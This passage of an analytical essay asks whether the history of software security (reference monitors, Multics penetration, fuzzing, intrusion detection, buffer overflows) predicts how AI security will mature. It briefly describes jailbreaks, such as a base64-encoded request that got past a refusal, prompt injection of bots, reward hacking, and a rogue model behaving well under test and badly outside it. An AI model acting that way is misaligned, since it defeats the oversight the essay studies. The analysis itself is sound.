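# Can the history of software security forecast how AI security practice will mature?

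## The claim to be tested and the terms it uses

Software security is the work of keeping computer programs from doing harm when someone tries to misuse them. Over several decades, its practitioners have developed methods such as attacking programs before criminals do, watching running systems for trouble and reading code for mistakes. AI security is the younger practice of protecting chatbots, AI agents (models that can run programs and use other tools on someone's behalf) and similar systems. Some of its practitioners came from software security and expect the new field to develop as the old one did.

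On that view, attacks first come through inputs, from people who treat the system as a closed box. Defenders then learn to watch the running system and confine it, and later to examine what happens inside it. If this three-stage claim is right, someone deciding in 2026 what to fund, buy or require could use the history of software security to predict the next steps.

### Attackers, defenders and what they can see

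An attacker is anyone who tries to make a system do what its owner does not want, and a defender is anyone who tries to prevent that. A vulnerability is a flaw an attacker can use. A patch is a change that removes the flaw or blocks its use. *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (Williams-King, Le and colleagues, 2025) shows a vulnerability in a few lines of the programming language C. A program sets aside room for 100 numbers, in positions 0 to 99, and stores a separate number called "target" next to them in memory. It then writes a 7 into position 100. That position does not exist, but C does not check, so the 7 overwrites "target". An attacker who can control such a write can often use it to gain the ability to read and change memory at will. Flaws of this kind are called memory-safety errors.

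People on both sides differ in how much of a system they can see. A person with black-box access can only send inputs and read outputs. White-box access also lets them study the system's internals, which for ordinary software are the source code that programmers wrote or the binary code that the machine runs. For AI models, *AI Lectures with Dr. Brumley, Part 3* distinguishes the two by whether a person has access to the weights and architecture, and allows for cases in between.

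Ordinary software consists of instructions that people wrote, and *Software Security Analysis in 2030 and Beyond* (2024) points out that most security analysis works by processing those instructions. A learned system gets its behaviour from weights instead. These are numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts little by little until the outputs are good. The research organisation RAND describes them as the learnable parameters that encode a model's core capabilities. Nobody wrote the weights, and a person who reads through them will not find a rule about what to refuse. On the way to its answer, the model computes a long series of intermediate numbers called activations, which change with every input while the weights stay the same.

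White-box access helps attackers too. An attacker who has an image classifier's weights can use the same procedure that trained it to calculate which tiny changes to the pixels will push it towards a wrong answer. The security researcher Nicholas Carlini said in *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, "If you can train your model, you can attack your model," and added that this had surprised him.

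A practice is standard practice when most major producers follow it without a customer having to ask. A research paper or a pilot at one company is not enough. The adoption lag of a practice is the number of years between its first publication and its becoming standard practice.

### The three stages

The first stage is the black-box input attack, in which an attacker or hired tester sends inputs and looks only at what comes back. *Security Mindset*, a 2022 post on the forum LessWrong by someone who had attacked and defended computer systems professionally since 2000, gives a good software example. The practitioner tested one organisation's website every year and each time got code through the same web form. The organisation kept writing longer filters against the previous year's attack but never fixed the underlying fault in how the site displayed what people typed.

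AI has close equivalents. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model produce what its developer trained it to refuse. Williams-King and colleagues asked a version of ChatGPT which tools they would need to cut down a stop sign, and it declined. When they asked again in base64, which encodes text as letters and digits, it answered, though mostly with nonsense. A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in material that a model processes, which the model follows as if it came from its user or developer. Users of the social network X posted messages telling automated accounts to disregard their instructions and draw a horse, and some of the accounts complied.

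In the second stage, defenders monitor and sandbox the running system. Monitoring means watching its inputs, outputs or actions for signs of attack or misbehaviour. Sandboxing means running it where it can reach only a restricted set of files, networks and tools. Malware analysts do both when they run a suspect program in a virtual machine (a simulated computer) and watch what it tries to do. In AI, *Agentic AI Security* (2025) describes sandboxing as a widely adopted way to test whether code written by a language model behaves safely. The word "sandbox" is also used more loosely. *AI Sandboxes* (2026) reserves "AI sandbox" for a bounded environment with instruments for measuring a system, and regulators use "sandbox" for supervised trials of new products. A sandbox in either of these senses is not evidence that AI systems are confined in daily use.

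The third stage is internal inspection, the examination of a system's working parts. The compiler for the programming language Rust, which translates source code into a runnable program, checks the code for memory-safety errors and rejects offending programs before they run, unless the programmer has marked a passage as unsafe. For learned systems, the closest equivalent in use is the activation probe, a small classifier that reads a model's activations to detect a property such as harmful intent. Tim Schulz, chief executive of Starseer, a company that builds tools for looking inside models, told the Silver Bullet Security Podcast in 2026 that probes are cheap, easy to train and much more effective than external filters at catching abuse, though he also called them a "baby step".

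This sequence appeals to security people because they recognise its first stage in AI. In the C example, a stranger's data ends up in memory that belongs to the program, and prompt injection similarly puts a stranger's text among the instructions. Gary McGraw, the podcast's host and a veteran writer on software security, remarked to Schulz that everyone is "reliving the days of malicious input". The absence of the later stages is familiar too. Schulz, who founded the AI red team (the in-house attackers) at the telecoms company Verizon, recalled a discussion in about 2024 of what would happen if a model went wrong. The security staff asked for the kind of records they get from every other system, but the machine-learning engineers had only a log of calls to the model.

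Access also helps explain the sequence. Anyone can send inputs to a system, but watching and confining it requires control of the place where it runs, and inspecting it requires access to its internals and the skill to read them. This explanation fits outsiders best, because the company that trained a model has had the weights from the start and does not have to wait for access.

The claim leaves open whether a later stage replaces an earlier one or is added to it, which matters for budgets. Carl Hurd, Schulz's co-founder at Starseer, took the first view in the abstract of a March 2026 conference talk, Thinkst's *Glass-Box Security* (2026), which promises to teach defenders to replace "fragile regex filters" (lists of forbidden text patterns) with tripwires inside the model. A buyer who believes this can stop paying for filters. The history of software gives this view little support, since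 the development teams in *Security Mindset* ran live tests and code-analysis tools side by side and could rarely match up the results. A later stage has replaced an earlier one if most producers drop the earlier practice once the later one is standard; otherwise, the costs of the two stages add up.

### Order, timing and cause

The three-stage claim bundles together three assertions, and each can be false while the others are true.

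ORDER is the claim that the stages come in the stated sequence. It could fail in two ways. If software makers adopted internal inspection as standard practice before monitoring and sandboxing, the precedent does not exist, whatever AI developers do. If AI developers make inspection standard first, or never make it standard, the precedent may be sound but AI has not followed it. Establishing either failure would require knowing when practices became standard. Dates of first publication are unsuitable because the sequence is already out of order by that measure. The attacks on image classifiers that researchers published in 2014 and 2015 generally relied on access to the weights, and they appeared years before chatbot jailbreaks.

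TIMING is the claim that the time software security practices took to become standard predicts when their AI counterparts will. If a software practice took 12 years to become standard, and its AI counterpart first appeared in print in 2023, the forecast is 2035. If the AI practice became standard in 2027, or was still rare in 2045, that would be strong evidence against TIMING. TIMING would also fail if software's lags varied too widely. Lags of 5 to 30 years, for example, would give a forecast of 2028 to 2053, which would be hard to prove wrong but too broad to plan by.

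Deciding which software security practice counts as the counterpart to an AI security practice is a further difficulty. Hurd's abstract calls a system that watches a model's internal state an "Internal EDR", after endpoint detection and response, the software that watches how programs behave on each of a company's machines. McGraw has compared the study of activations to reverse engineering with a disassembler, a tool that turns binary code back into readable instructions. Activation probes are a kind of monitoring under the first comparison and a kind of code inspection under the second. Each comparison has its own lag and therefore its own forecast, so someone who picks the comparison after seeing the dates can get nearly any answer.

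CAUSE is the claim that the pressures that changed software makers' habits will change AI developers' habits too. *Security Mindset* identifies one such pressure as leaders' support for security work, by which it means incentives. In its author's experience, this support was the most reliable predictor of an organisation's rate of security defects. The paper also describes a pressure that was mostly missing, a lasting fall in share price after a breach. The retailer TJX suffered one of the largest data breaches in history and paid millions of dollars in fines, but its share price soon recovered.

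Evidence against CAUSE would be an AI developer adopting a practice for a reason with no real parallel in software, or AI developers facing the same pressures as software makers without changing their practices. The first is quite possible. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind's plan for the safety of very capable AI, recommends borrowing mechanisms that protect computers against untrusted applications and disloyal insiders, such as sandboxing, partly to protect against the model itself. The plan calls its thinking here "particularly tentative". A developer who sandboxes its own model out of distrust would move to stage two as ORDER requires, but its reason would count against CAUSE, because few software makers ever sandboxed a product out of fear of what it was trying to do.

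CAUSE is the easiest of the three to neglect because a forecast can come true without it, but it matters when conditions change. If inspection spreads among AI developers because a few laboratories happen to employ many researchers who enjoy taking models apart, it could stop spreading when those laboratories stop hiring them, and forecasters could not predict this from any lag in the history of software.

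### Who argues from software security to AI

Although the claim is intuitively appealing, its full sequence is hard to find in print. The closest version is in *No Security Meter for AI* (2026), from the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, a nonprofit research group that McGraw co-founded. The institute likens AI security in 2026 to software security in 1998, when the industry talked about buffer overflows (writes past the end of a block of memory, as in the C example) and penetration testing (hired attacks on a finished system) much as it now talks about prompt injection and red teaming. Software security then moved from black-box penetration testing, through white-box analysis of code and design, to standards that cover how a producer works. The institute says a similar move will "probably" work for AI.

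That history also has stages, but they are different. It omits monitoring and sandboxing, puts inspection in the middle, and ends with process. The institute's example of this last stage is the Building Security In Maturity Model, which it treats as a de facto standard. The history also describes how people measured security, which need not match how they achieved it. The passage has been reused at least twice, and a reader could easily mistake the copies for independent forecasts that agree. Schneier (2026) reprinted it in *On AI Security* under the words "Good report", and McGraw (2026) used it again in *No Security Meter for AI* as the abstract of a talk at Purdue University in November.

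The step from the second stage to the third comes from Hurd. According to notes on the March talk, also titled *Glass-Box Security*, the argument is that today's controls, which sit on the host machine or the network, correspond to the signature scanners that preceded behavioural tools in software security, so the next step is to look inside the model. Hurd's company sells this kind of inspection, and McGraw sits on its advisory board. These ties don't make them wrong, but the three-stage claim combines two partial histories whose sources are not independent of each other.

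Giovanni Vigna, a security expert at the University of California, Santa Barbara who uses AI, expects the third stage to look different. He told the Silver Bullet Security Podcast that he considers work on activations important but treats language models as black boxes. He expects explanations to come from the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before answering, rather than from the weights. McGraw objected that the model might be lying in its chain of thought, and Vigna agreed that it might.

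Williams-King and colleagues (the others are Linh Le, Adam Oberman and Yoshua Bengio) make the most detailed comparison, and they say openly that they hope it will help "predict what is likely to happen next". They draw six lessons:

1. Prompt injection resembles memory corruption. Where data and instructions have no firm boundary, defenders cannot win the arms race and should build a different environment.
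2. The search for jailbreaks resembles the search for zero-day exploits, attacks that defenders have never seen. Attacks are far cheaper than defences, and only heavy investment up front can restore the balance.
3. Safety fine-tuning, the extra training that teaches a finished model to refuse, adds security late. Internet routing got its security late as well, and gaps remain.
4. Reward hacking, in which a model earns its score without doing the intended task, resembles a network operator announcing false routes to capture other people's traffic. Both call for separate verification.
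5. Malicious software often behaves well inside a virtual machine and badly outside it. A rogue model could do the same, so good conduct in a test environment proves little.
6. Where failure would be catastrophic, engineers need formal methods, meaning mathematical guarantees about what a system will do.

The sixth lesson has the weakest support. Its evidence is that NASA spends about $30 million a year on a 400,000-line program and gets 0.01 bugs per thousand lines, compared with 15 to 50 in ordinary professional code. That is a good argument for expensive engineering, but not much of one for proof in particular.

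Two predictions follow from the six lessons. The first is that attackers will keep winning until defenders find "more principled" defences. The second is that it will be hard to keep long-run control of models and to specify rewards that capture what people want. Neither includes a date or a sequence of stages. The first prediction is also hard to score, since any defence that held up would probably be called "principled" afterwards. The lessons also do not lead towards stage three. The fifth lesson is a warning about relying on stage two, and the first and sixth lessons recommend redesign and proof, which would remove whole classes of flaw instead of finding flaws by inspection.

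*Security Mindset* has no staged forecast either. Its author spent years looking for ways to make whole classes of flaw impossible, and found scalable ones for roughly 80% of web application vulnerabilities. The author doubts that this approach will carry over to AI, because it works by limiting what developers can do. The post is also too pessimistic about the usefulness of history to support the three-stage claim. The software industry found the right fix for its web-form problem only after many wrong ones, and the author thinks researchers trying to align very capable AI will probably not get as many tries.

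Stewart Baker examines institutions in a 2025 study for Microsoft, *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*. The study starts in the 1960s, when time-sharing first let several people use one computer at once and defence and intelligence customers began to worry about their secrets. Many experts thought the answer was to set security standards and test systems against them. Baker judges the result "at best a partial success" and thinks its failures may show how AI standards will fare. Microsoft's overview of this and seven other case studies, *Learning from other domains to advance AI evaluation and testing*, adds that, according to the experts Microsoft consulted, early design choices carry what Baker called the "DNA" of their moment and are difficult to undo later. That bears on TIMING, since a poor early standard could hold back better practice. Camille Stewart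 Gloster, a former US deputy national cyber director, takes a more favourable view of the same field in *What AI Policy Can Learn From Cyber*, saying that cybersecurity established itself by turning best practice into adaptable standards, and believes AI can do the same.

Bruce Schneier, a cryptographer and security writer, had earlier drawn on a different history. *Attacking Machine Learning Systems* (Schneier, 2023) compared the study of attacks on machine learning to cryptanalysis, or code-breaking, in the 1990s, when the field was young and had plenty of room for clever mathematical papers. He concluded that most real attackers would get in through insecure software around the model. To the extent that he is right, part of AI security is ordinary software security, and that part's practices may arrive on software's existing schedule without the model's internals having to pass through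 any stages.

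## In what order software security practices appeared

One of the earliest documents on software security, *Security Controls for Computer Systems* (Ware, 1970), already contains every practice that the three-stage claim puts in sequence. It presents the recommendations of a task force on computers that several people used at once, which ARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, organised in October 1967. The military had until then protected its secrets by locking the whole computer away, but that stopped working when people with different clearances, some at distant terminals, began to share a machine.

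Ware wanted inspectors who had not designed the system to list every piece of hardware and software that security depended on, then work out the logic of each, how it could fail and what a failure would do. The system would record every log-on, every attempt to open a forbidden file and every program that stopped abnormally, in enough detail for a security officer to monitor events as they happened. Hardware would confine each user's program to its own part of memory and suspend any program that tried an instruction reserved for the operating system. On systems with very sensitive data, testers would also make "deliberate diagnostic attempts at penetration", some without warning.

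The report only recommended these measures, and few people could read it at first. The Defense Department kept it classified until 1975, and the general public got it only in 1979. Ware did not think the measures would make it safe to let people without clearances use a machine that held secrets, partly because nobody could verify that a large program was free of errors.

Before 1970, at least one developer had designed a system so that its security controls could be inspected. ADEPT-50, a time-sharing system that ARPA paid for in the late 1960s, kept those controls in an isolated portion of the software. Weissman, in *Security Controls In The ADEPT 50 Time Sharing System*, wrote that this allowed someone to check that portion for correctness and completeness. According to Lipner, in *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book*, a 1969 review for the Air Force found the system too risky and limited,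 and the projects that had planned to use it wound down.

### The reference monitor

The Air Force still needed shared machines. Its Military Airlift Command ran a mostly unclassified cargo and passenger service but occasionally had to keep a mission secret, and it wanted to do both kinds of work on the same computers. In 1972 a panel of experts, several of them from Ware's task force, met six times to plan a research programme. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) describes the threat that worried the panel most, a malicious user with a legitimate account and the ability to write programs.

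The panel's answer was the reference monitor, a component that checks every attempt by a program to use a file, a device or another program. The checks follow a table. Each row is a user or a program acting for one, each column is something they might want to use, and each cell lists what they may do with it, such as read or write. The component has to meet three requirements:

1. Nobody can tamper with it.
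2. The system always invokes it, with no exceptions for favoured programs.
3. It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

Anderson applied these requirements to GCOS III, the operating system of a Honeywell computer. The hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory, but this check was not always in force, because a program had to call the operating system to read a file, and most of GCOS ran with the check switched off. GCOS itself did not qualify as the reference monitor either, because it and its supporting software had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many for anyone to analyse completely. Anderson added that several teams had already broken into it.

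Such teams of hired attackers, known as tiger teams, had never failed in any attempt the panel knew of. The panel nevertheless considered them weak evidence that a system was secure. A successful attack finds one flaw, and a failed attack shows only that that particular team did not get in. Anderson estimated that breaking into an ordinary system would cost less than $3,000, or about $8,000 after the owner had repaired every known flaw. In one case, the owner and manufacturer spent 10 to 15 person-years making more than 250 changes to a system after a break-in. The next attack succeeded with less than one person-week of effort.

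The panel therefore recommended spending about $8 million on a prototype whose security could be established by analysis. It estimated that going without such systems cost the Air Force $100 million a year, mostly for duplicate machines and staff.

This episode partly fits the three-stage claim, since people attacked systems, found that patching did not help and turned to the design. But it was over by 1972, and monitoring played little part in it. The attacks were also not black-box attacks, because the tiger teams read the code before breaking in. *Security Test and Evaluation Tools* (Hollingworth, Glaseman and Hopwood, 1974) described the penetration testing of the day as "manually examining system source materials for security vulnerabilities".

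### What reading the code of Multics revealed

The best record of how this worked comes from Multics, a time-sharing system that MIT helped to develop and Honeywell sold. Its designers made security a main goal from the start. Two Air Force officers, Paul Karger and Roger Schell, examined it between March 1972 and June 1973 and published the results in *Multics Security Evaluation* (1974). They had no privileged accounts on the machines they attacked, but they had the source code, because any user of the MIT installation could read it.

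One of their attacks shows how the code was useful. Multics arranged programs in rings of privilege, with the core of the operating system in ring 0. When a user's program asked ring 0 to write a result, it passed a pointer, which is the address to write to. A checking routine followed the pointer and confirmed that the user had permission to write there. Ring 0 then followed the pointer again and wrote the result.

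Karger and Schell noticed that the hardware offered a type of pointer that advanced to a new address each time the machine followed it. The checking routine would follow it to an address the user was allowed to change, and ring 0 would then follow it to one that only ring 0 was allowed to change. Someone sending random requests would have been unlikely to find this combination, but reading the checking routine could reveal that it had overlooked this kind of pointer.

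Inspection could also miss vulnerabilities. The Multics developers had unlocked a register (a small store inside the processor) that ring 0 code assumed was locked. They began to audit all ring 0 code for that assumption but never finished. Karger and Schell guessed that the audit had missed something, looked, and found a way in.

They also planted a trap door, a hidden way around the security controls, in the copy of Multics that MIT developers worked on. Karger and Schell (2002) recounted in *Thirty Years Later* that Honeywell shipped it to the Pentagon without noticing. Their 1974 report contained a hint about it. The trap door came to light about a year later, during a security audit at General Motors, because the altered routine returned an odd error.

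The evaluation helped win joint funding from the Air Force, ARPA and Honeywell to rebuild Multics around a security kernel, the software part of a reference monitor. Lipner reports that the arrangement had collapsed by 1976, largely because some senior Air Force officials believed industry would solve any problem worth solving. ARPA then stepped in, and by the late 1970s it was funding or co-funding at least four secure operating systems, all based on kernels. The government's next idea was to grade commercial products, which led to the Orange Book, the Defense Department's 1983 grading criteria.

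A few specialised products used fully analysable kernels, but Karger and Schell wrote in 2002 that the big vendors of ordinary products "largely ignore" the technology. To show how much larger systems had become, they compared Multics with SELinux, a security extension for the Linux operating system. The whole ring 0 supervisor of Multics took up about 628 kilobytes in 1973, which people considered very large. SELinux's security module and example policy alone took up an estimated 1,767 kilobytes, not counting Linux itself.

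### From human readers to static analysis

Programs of that size are too long for people to read closely, so inspecting them required automated tools. Hollingworth and colleagues called existing techniques "quite primitive" in 1974 and proposed tools to improve them. In the late 1970s programmers at Bell Labs could use lint, a program that searched C code for suspicious constructions. Static analysis of very large programs became practical around 2000, when Dawson Engler's group at Stanford University used it to find hundreds of errors in Linux and other systems. Members of the group later founded the company Coverity, and Microsoft ran its own analysis tools on Windows in the same period.

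A static analyser checks source code without running it. It maps the paths that execution could take and tracks what it can infer about each value along each path. Suppose the C program with room for 100 numbers gets the position to write to from a stranger's file. The analyser treats that position as if it could be any value. If it finds a path from the file to the write on which nothing checks the position, it reports a possible memory-safety error.

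No tool can decide in general which paths a program can actually take. An analyser has to approximate, so it will either miss some errors or report some that cannot happen. Commercial tools accepted missed errors to keep false alarms down, because programmers who see too many false alarms stop reading the reports. Static analysis can therefore find many flaws but cannot show that none remain, which makes it much weaker than the complete analysis Anderson's panel wanted.

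### Monitoring

Someone had to read Ware's log. The plan in Anderson's second volume included research on "security surveillance" alongside research on how to certify systems, so the panel expected to fund monitoring and inspection together. In 1980 Anderson wrote a separate report on audit trails, the records a system keeps of who did what. It distinguished outsiders from insiders, and insiders using someone else's account from those misusing their own. Someone using a stolen account might behave differently from its owner, which suggested comparing each day's records with what was normal for that account.

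Dorothy Denning turned this idea into a general model of intrusion detection, published in 1986 and 1987. The system keeps a profile of each user's past behaviour, such as the average number of files opened in an hour and the standard deviation, which measures how much that number usually varies. It raises an alarm when a new observation lies more than d standard deviations from the average. Whatever the pattern of behaviour, the chance that a normal observation raises an alarm is at most 1/d², or 1 in 16 for d = 4.

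The formula also shows the method's main weakness, which is the number of false alarms it allows. A system that makes 100,000 such observations a day could raise up to 6,250 false alarms a day without breaking the guarantee. The actual number is usually much lower than this worst case, but because attacks are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can produce far more false alarms than true ones.

Karger and Schell raised a different objection. A professional attacker rehearses on a duplicate machine, as they had done, so monitoring software has only one anomaly to detect before the intruder erases the evidence. Human monitors seem to have been no better. When one of Karger and Schell's attempts crashed Multics, the maintenance staff, unaware of the attack, attributed the crash to a disk error.

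Antivirus software, on sale from about 1987, took a simpler approach and searched files for byte sequences known from earlier viruses. It is hard to place in any scheme of stages because it protects a running machine by examining programs' code. Endpoint detection and response, named in 2013, is closer to Denning's idea. It records which programs start, what they change and what they contact, and looks for suspicious combinations.

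### Sandboxing

Confinement is the oldest of the practices, at least in its basic form. Ware noted that many machines already had hardware to keep users' programs apart. IBM went further in the late 1960s with CP-67, which gave each user a virtual machine that could run its own operating system. Anderson's panel considered this design as one of two ways to build a secure system, in which the security kernel would divide the hardware among the virtual machines.

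These methods protected users from one another but not from programs they chose to run, a gap that mattered much more once people were downloading software from strangers. In 1993 researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, published software fault isolation, which confines a program by altering its machine code. Just before each instruction that writes to memory, it inserts instructions that overwrite the leading digits of the address with those of the program's permitted region. An erroneous or malicious write then lands inside that region, where it can damage only the program itself.

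Java brought sandboxing to the public in 1995. A web page could contain a small Java program, which the browser ran without access to the visitor's files. The browser first used a verifier to check the code for tricks that might let it break out of the sandbox, such as treating an ordinary number as a memory address. Software fault isolation also depends on a check, because whoever loads a program from an untrusted source has to confirm that it contains the protective instructions. Both kinds of sandbox depend on inspecting code, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that inspection belongs to a later stage.

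Google's Chrome browser, released in 2008, applied sandboxing to Google's own code. Chrome handles web pages in separate processes that cannot freely read or write files. Its designers assumed that the code for displaying pages would always contain exploitable flaws, so they built the sandbox so that an attacker who found one would need a second flaw to get out. Apple also sandboxed the apps in its new iPhone store that year, and over the next decade sandboxing became standard in browsers and phones.

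Sandboxing and monitoring can also depend on each other. *AI Sandboxes* mentions virtual-machine introspection, in which a privileged monitor observes the system inside a virtual machine. The virtual machine's isolation keeps the monitor out of reach of the software it observes.

### How feedback from inside improved testing from outside

Simple black-box testing came surprisingly late. Barton Miller of the University of Wisconsin was working over a telephone line during a storm when noise on the line corrupted his typing and crashed ordinary Unix programs. He had students write a program that fed random characters to other programs and recorded which ones crashed or hung. In a study published in 1990, they tested about 90 utility programs on seven versions of Unix, and between a quarter and a third failed on each version. The test required no source code and almost no skill. Huang, Zhao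 and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Based Fuzzing Techniques*, call the students' program the first fuzzing tool and say that fuzzing remained mostly black-box, with random changes to inputs, until 2005.

Random inputs are unlikely to trigger a bug that requires specific values. Suppose a program checks whether a file's first four bytes spell FUZZ and crashes only if they do. Each byte has 256 possible values, so a random file has one chance in 256⁴, or about 4.3 billion, of passing the check. A tester who sees only the program's outputs can't tell that a file starting with FUZA came closer than one starting with QQQQ, because the program rejects both in the same way.

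Microsoft's SAGE, which its developers described in 2008, got past such checks by examining the program as it ran:

1. Run the program on an ordinary file and record every decision that depends on the file's contents, such as "the first byte is not F".
2. Pick one decision and reverse it, so that the condition becomes "the first byte is F".
3. Give the conditions to a solver, a program that looks for values satisfying all of them at once.
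4. Run the program on the file the solver produces, and repeat.

Four rounds of this produce a file that starts with FUZZ. This is white-box fuzzing, which Huang and colleagues say could in theory reach every path through a program. In practice, the number of paths rises sharply as programs grow, and recording and solving are slow.

American Fuzzy Lop (AFL), which Michał Zalewski released in 2013, used much less information and ran much faster. It adds a few instructions at each branch of the program to record which branches an input reaches. When a random change to an input reaches a new branch, AFL keeps the changed input and makes further changes to it. If the program compares the four bytes one at a time, AFL keeps a file that starts with F, then one that starts with FU, and so on, because each reaches a new branch. A fuzzer that changes one of the four bytes at random on each try has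 one chance in 1,024 of getting the next byte right, so it needs about 4,096 tries on average to match all four, instead of billions.

The advantage disappears if the program compares all four bytes at once, because then a partial match doesn't trigger a new branch. A solver handles that case easily, which is one reason later tools combined the two methods. Developers also began building programs with extra checks that stop the program at the first memory-safety error, since many such errors do damage without causing a crash. In 2016 Google started OSS-Fuzz, a service that fuzzes important open-source programs continuously on its own machines.

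Fuzzing did move from outside the program to inside it. Testers began with only inputs and outputs, and got much better results once they could see part of what the program was doing. But black-box fuzzing is still in use. Of the 14 fuzzers built on language models that Huang and colleagues surveyed, nine are black-box, four use partial information such as branch coverage, and one is white-box. Black-box fuzzing is the oldest form, and it has become attractive again because language models can write plausible inputs without any feedback from the program.

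### The two dates side by side

The dates of first publication below are fairly firm, although some practices had similar predecessors. The dates when each practice became standard are estimates and could be wrong by several years. Customers run most monitoring tools themselves, so for monitoring the last column shows when most large organisations had adopted it. Under a stricter test, whether producers supply the tool by default, antivirus became standard only in 2012, when Microsoft built it into Windows 8.

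| Practice | Kind | First published form | Standard practice (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware separation of users' programs | Sandboxing | 1960s | 1970s on shared machines, about 2001 on home computers |
| Security review of code by people | Inspection | 1970 | Mid-2000s |
| Audit logs | Monitoring | 1970 | 1990s |
| Penetration testing | Input testing, at first with source code | 1970 | Early 2000s |
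| Reference monitor small enough to analyse fully | Inspection | 1972 | Never, in general-purpose systems |
| Static analysis for security | Inspection | 1974, as a proposal | About 2010 |
| Intrusion detection | Monitoring | 1980 | About 2000 |
| Antivirus software | Monitoring | About 1987 | Late 1990s |
| Black-box fuzzing | Input testing | 1990 | Late 2000s |
| Confinement of single applications | Sandboxing | 1993 | Early to mid-2010s |
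| White-box fuzzing | Input testing with inspection | Mid-2000s | Still specialised |
| Coverage-guided fuzzing | Input testing with inspection | About 2007, popular from 2013 | Late 2010s |
| Endpoint detection and response | Monitoring | About 2013 | About 2020 |

The dates in the first column do not support the three-stage claim. In 1970, experts recommended inspection, monitoring, confinement and attack testing in the same document. Over the following decade, the US government spent millions of dollars on systems that people could inspect, but the cheap black-box test that anyone could run did not appear until 1990.

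Software producers kept earlier practices as they added later ones. A large producer in the 2020s hires penetration testers, fuzzes its programs, analyses the code, isolates the parts most exposed to attack and keeps logs. Each method finds or stops problems that the others miss, as the Multics pointer and the 250 futile repairs had already suggested in the 1970s.

### The case for counting mass adoption

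A defender of the three stages can fairly object that the 1970s should hardly count. A few defence projects built systems for a few defence customers, and most failed or stayed small. Lipner finds Anderson's report "surprisingly silent" about the commercial computer industry, which later supplied nearly everyone. In any case, ORDER is a claim about standard practice, so it should be tested against the last column.

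The claim is better supported by that measure. Through much of the 1990s, outsiders found flaws by attacking products, and producers then patched them. Customers bought antivirus software and then intrusion detection. Systematic code analysis spread among producers in the following decade, partly because Microsoft changed its policy in 2002. Monitoring therefore became standard roughly ten years before static analysis, and that order would hold even if the estimates were off by a few years.

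The rest of the sequence fits badly. Sandboxing is supposed to arrive together with monitoring, but the confinement of single applications became standard after static analysis or, at the earliest, at about the same time. Counting the hardware separation of users' programs instead, which was standard on shared machines by the 1970s, would put sandboxing ahead of inspection, but also some twenty years ahead of monitoring and of the wave of outside attacks that supposedly started the sequence. Input testing fits no better. Attacks by outsiders came early, as they would in almost any field, but fuzzing became routine among producers at about the same time as static analysis, and the estimates are too rough to establish which came first.

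Software producers, like AI developers, have always had access to their own systems, yet most took more than 30 years after Ware's report to examine their source code systematically for security flaws. Lack of access therefore does not explain the delay in inspection either. The history of software security gives some reason to expect monitoring to become standard among AI developers before inspection does, but no good reason to expect sandboxing to be settled first.

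## How long software defences took to become standard

In 1985, Samuel Redwine and William Riddle published the best-known estimate of how long a software idea takes to reach ordinary programmers. The US Defense Department was worried at the time that new methods were arriving too slowly for its growing systems. Redwine and Riddle gathered case studies of about 15 technologies, mostly from the 1960s and 1970s. The technologies listed in *Understanding and Improving Technology Transfer in Software Engineering* (Pfleeger, 1999) include fields such as compiler construction and formal verification (mathematical proof that a program meets its specification), ideas such as structured programming, the Unix operating system and an Air Force regulation.

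Redwine and Riddle divided each history into six phases:

1. Basic research: people explore ideas and recognise a problem.
2. Concept formulation: researchers settle on compatible ideas and publish partial solutions.
3. Development and extension: people try the technology out and generalise it.
4. Internal enhancement and exploration: its developers use it on real problems and write training material.
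5. External enhancement and exploration: people outside the original group do the same.
6. Popularisation: companies sell supported versions, and use spreads to 40% and then 70% of the community.

Technologies took between 11 and 23 years to get from phase 2 to the threshold of phase 6, with a mean of 17. Once developed, a technology took an average of 7.5 years to become widely available. Those 7.5 years are probably the last part of the 17, since *What makes good research in software engineering?* (Shaw, 2002) puts about ten years of the total in phases 2 and 3.

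The 17-year figure covers only the time until a technology is ready to spread, before most producers have adopted it, so it understates the adoption lag. It also rests on few cases, because only six of the technologies had reached phase 6 by 1985, according to *Software Technology Maturation and Software Security* (Locklear, 2019), and the full time could not be measured for the rest. Redwine and Riddle, whose figure supporters of TIMING would most like to use, themselves raised a direct objection to it when they warned that predicting one technology's timeline from the timelines of others would be difficult, if not impossible.

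Later writers kept the rough figure but criticised the model. Pfleeger objected that Redwine and Riddle had defined "technology" too loosely, so their average mixes broad disciplines with single products. She also pointed out that a percentage of the whole community means little for a tool that only some programmers need. *A Conceptual Framework for Software Technology Transition* (1993), from the Software Engineering Institute, replaced the single line of phases with three intersecting cycles for research, product development and adoption inside organisations. *Impact of Software Engineering Research in Practice* (Kotti, Gousios and Spinellis, 2022) reviewed a later set of case studies in which some ideas also took as long as 15 to 20 years, though researchers moving between universities and companies could shorten the process.

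Locklear applied the six phases to software security as a whole by sorting 50 heavily cited publications. Locklear dated the basic research phase to 1995 to 2001 and found too little evidence to say that the field had reached popularisation by 2019. This is weak evidence about adoption, because a search of titles shows what people wrote about rather than what software producers did. The time that individual defences took to become standard is more informative.

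### A buffer overflow

Memory-safety errors have the longest record. The classic case needs only a few lines of C:

```c
void read_name(void) {
    char name[16];
    gets(name);
}
```

The function sets aside 16 bytes for `name`, and `gets` then copies in a line of input of any length. The program keeps `name` in a region of memory called the stack. A little further along the stack is the return address, where the processor continues when the function ends. An attacker sends enough bytes to fill `name` and overwrite the return address with an address of their own. In the original form of the attack, the first bytes are machine code and the new address points back to them, so the processor runs the attacker's code when the function ends.

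*Buffer Overflows and History* (Shostack + Friends, 2008) points out that Anderson's panel had described an unchecked copy of this kind in 1972. In November 1988 Robert Morris's worm spread across the internet using a call to `gets` in a Unix program named fingerd. No defence aimed at the attack appeared for almost nine more years. *Memory Errors*, a history by van der Veen, dutt-Sharma and colleagues, credits public instructions for attackers, above all an article by a writer calling himself Aleph One, with starting the discussion of countermeasures.

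Shostack + Friends take this as a lesson in the harm secrecy does. The dates fit, since the first defence came 25 years after the panel's report but only about five months after Aleph One's article of November 1996. But the internet was also growing quickly in those years, which would have given defenders a reason to act anyway.

### The defences and their dates

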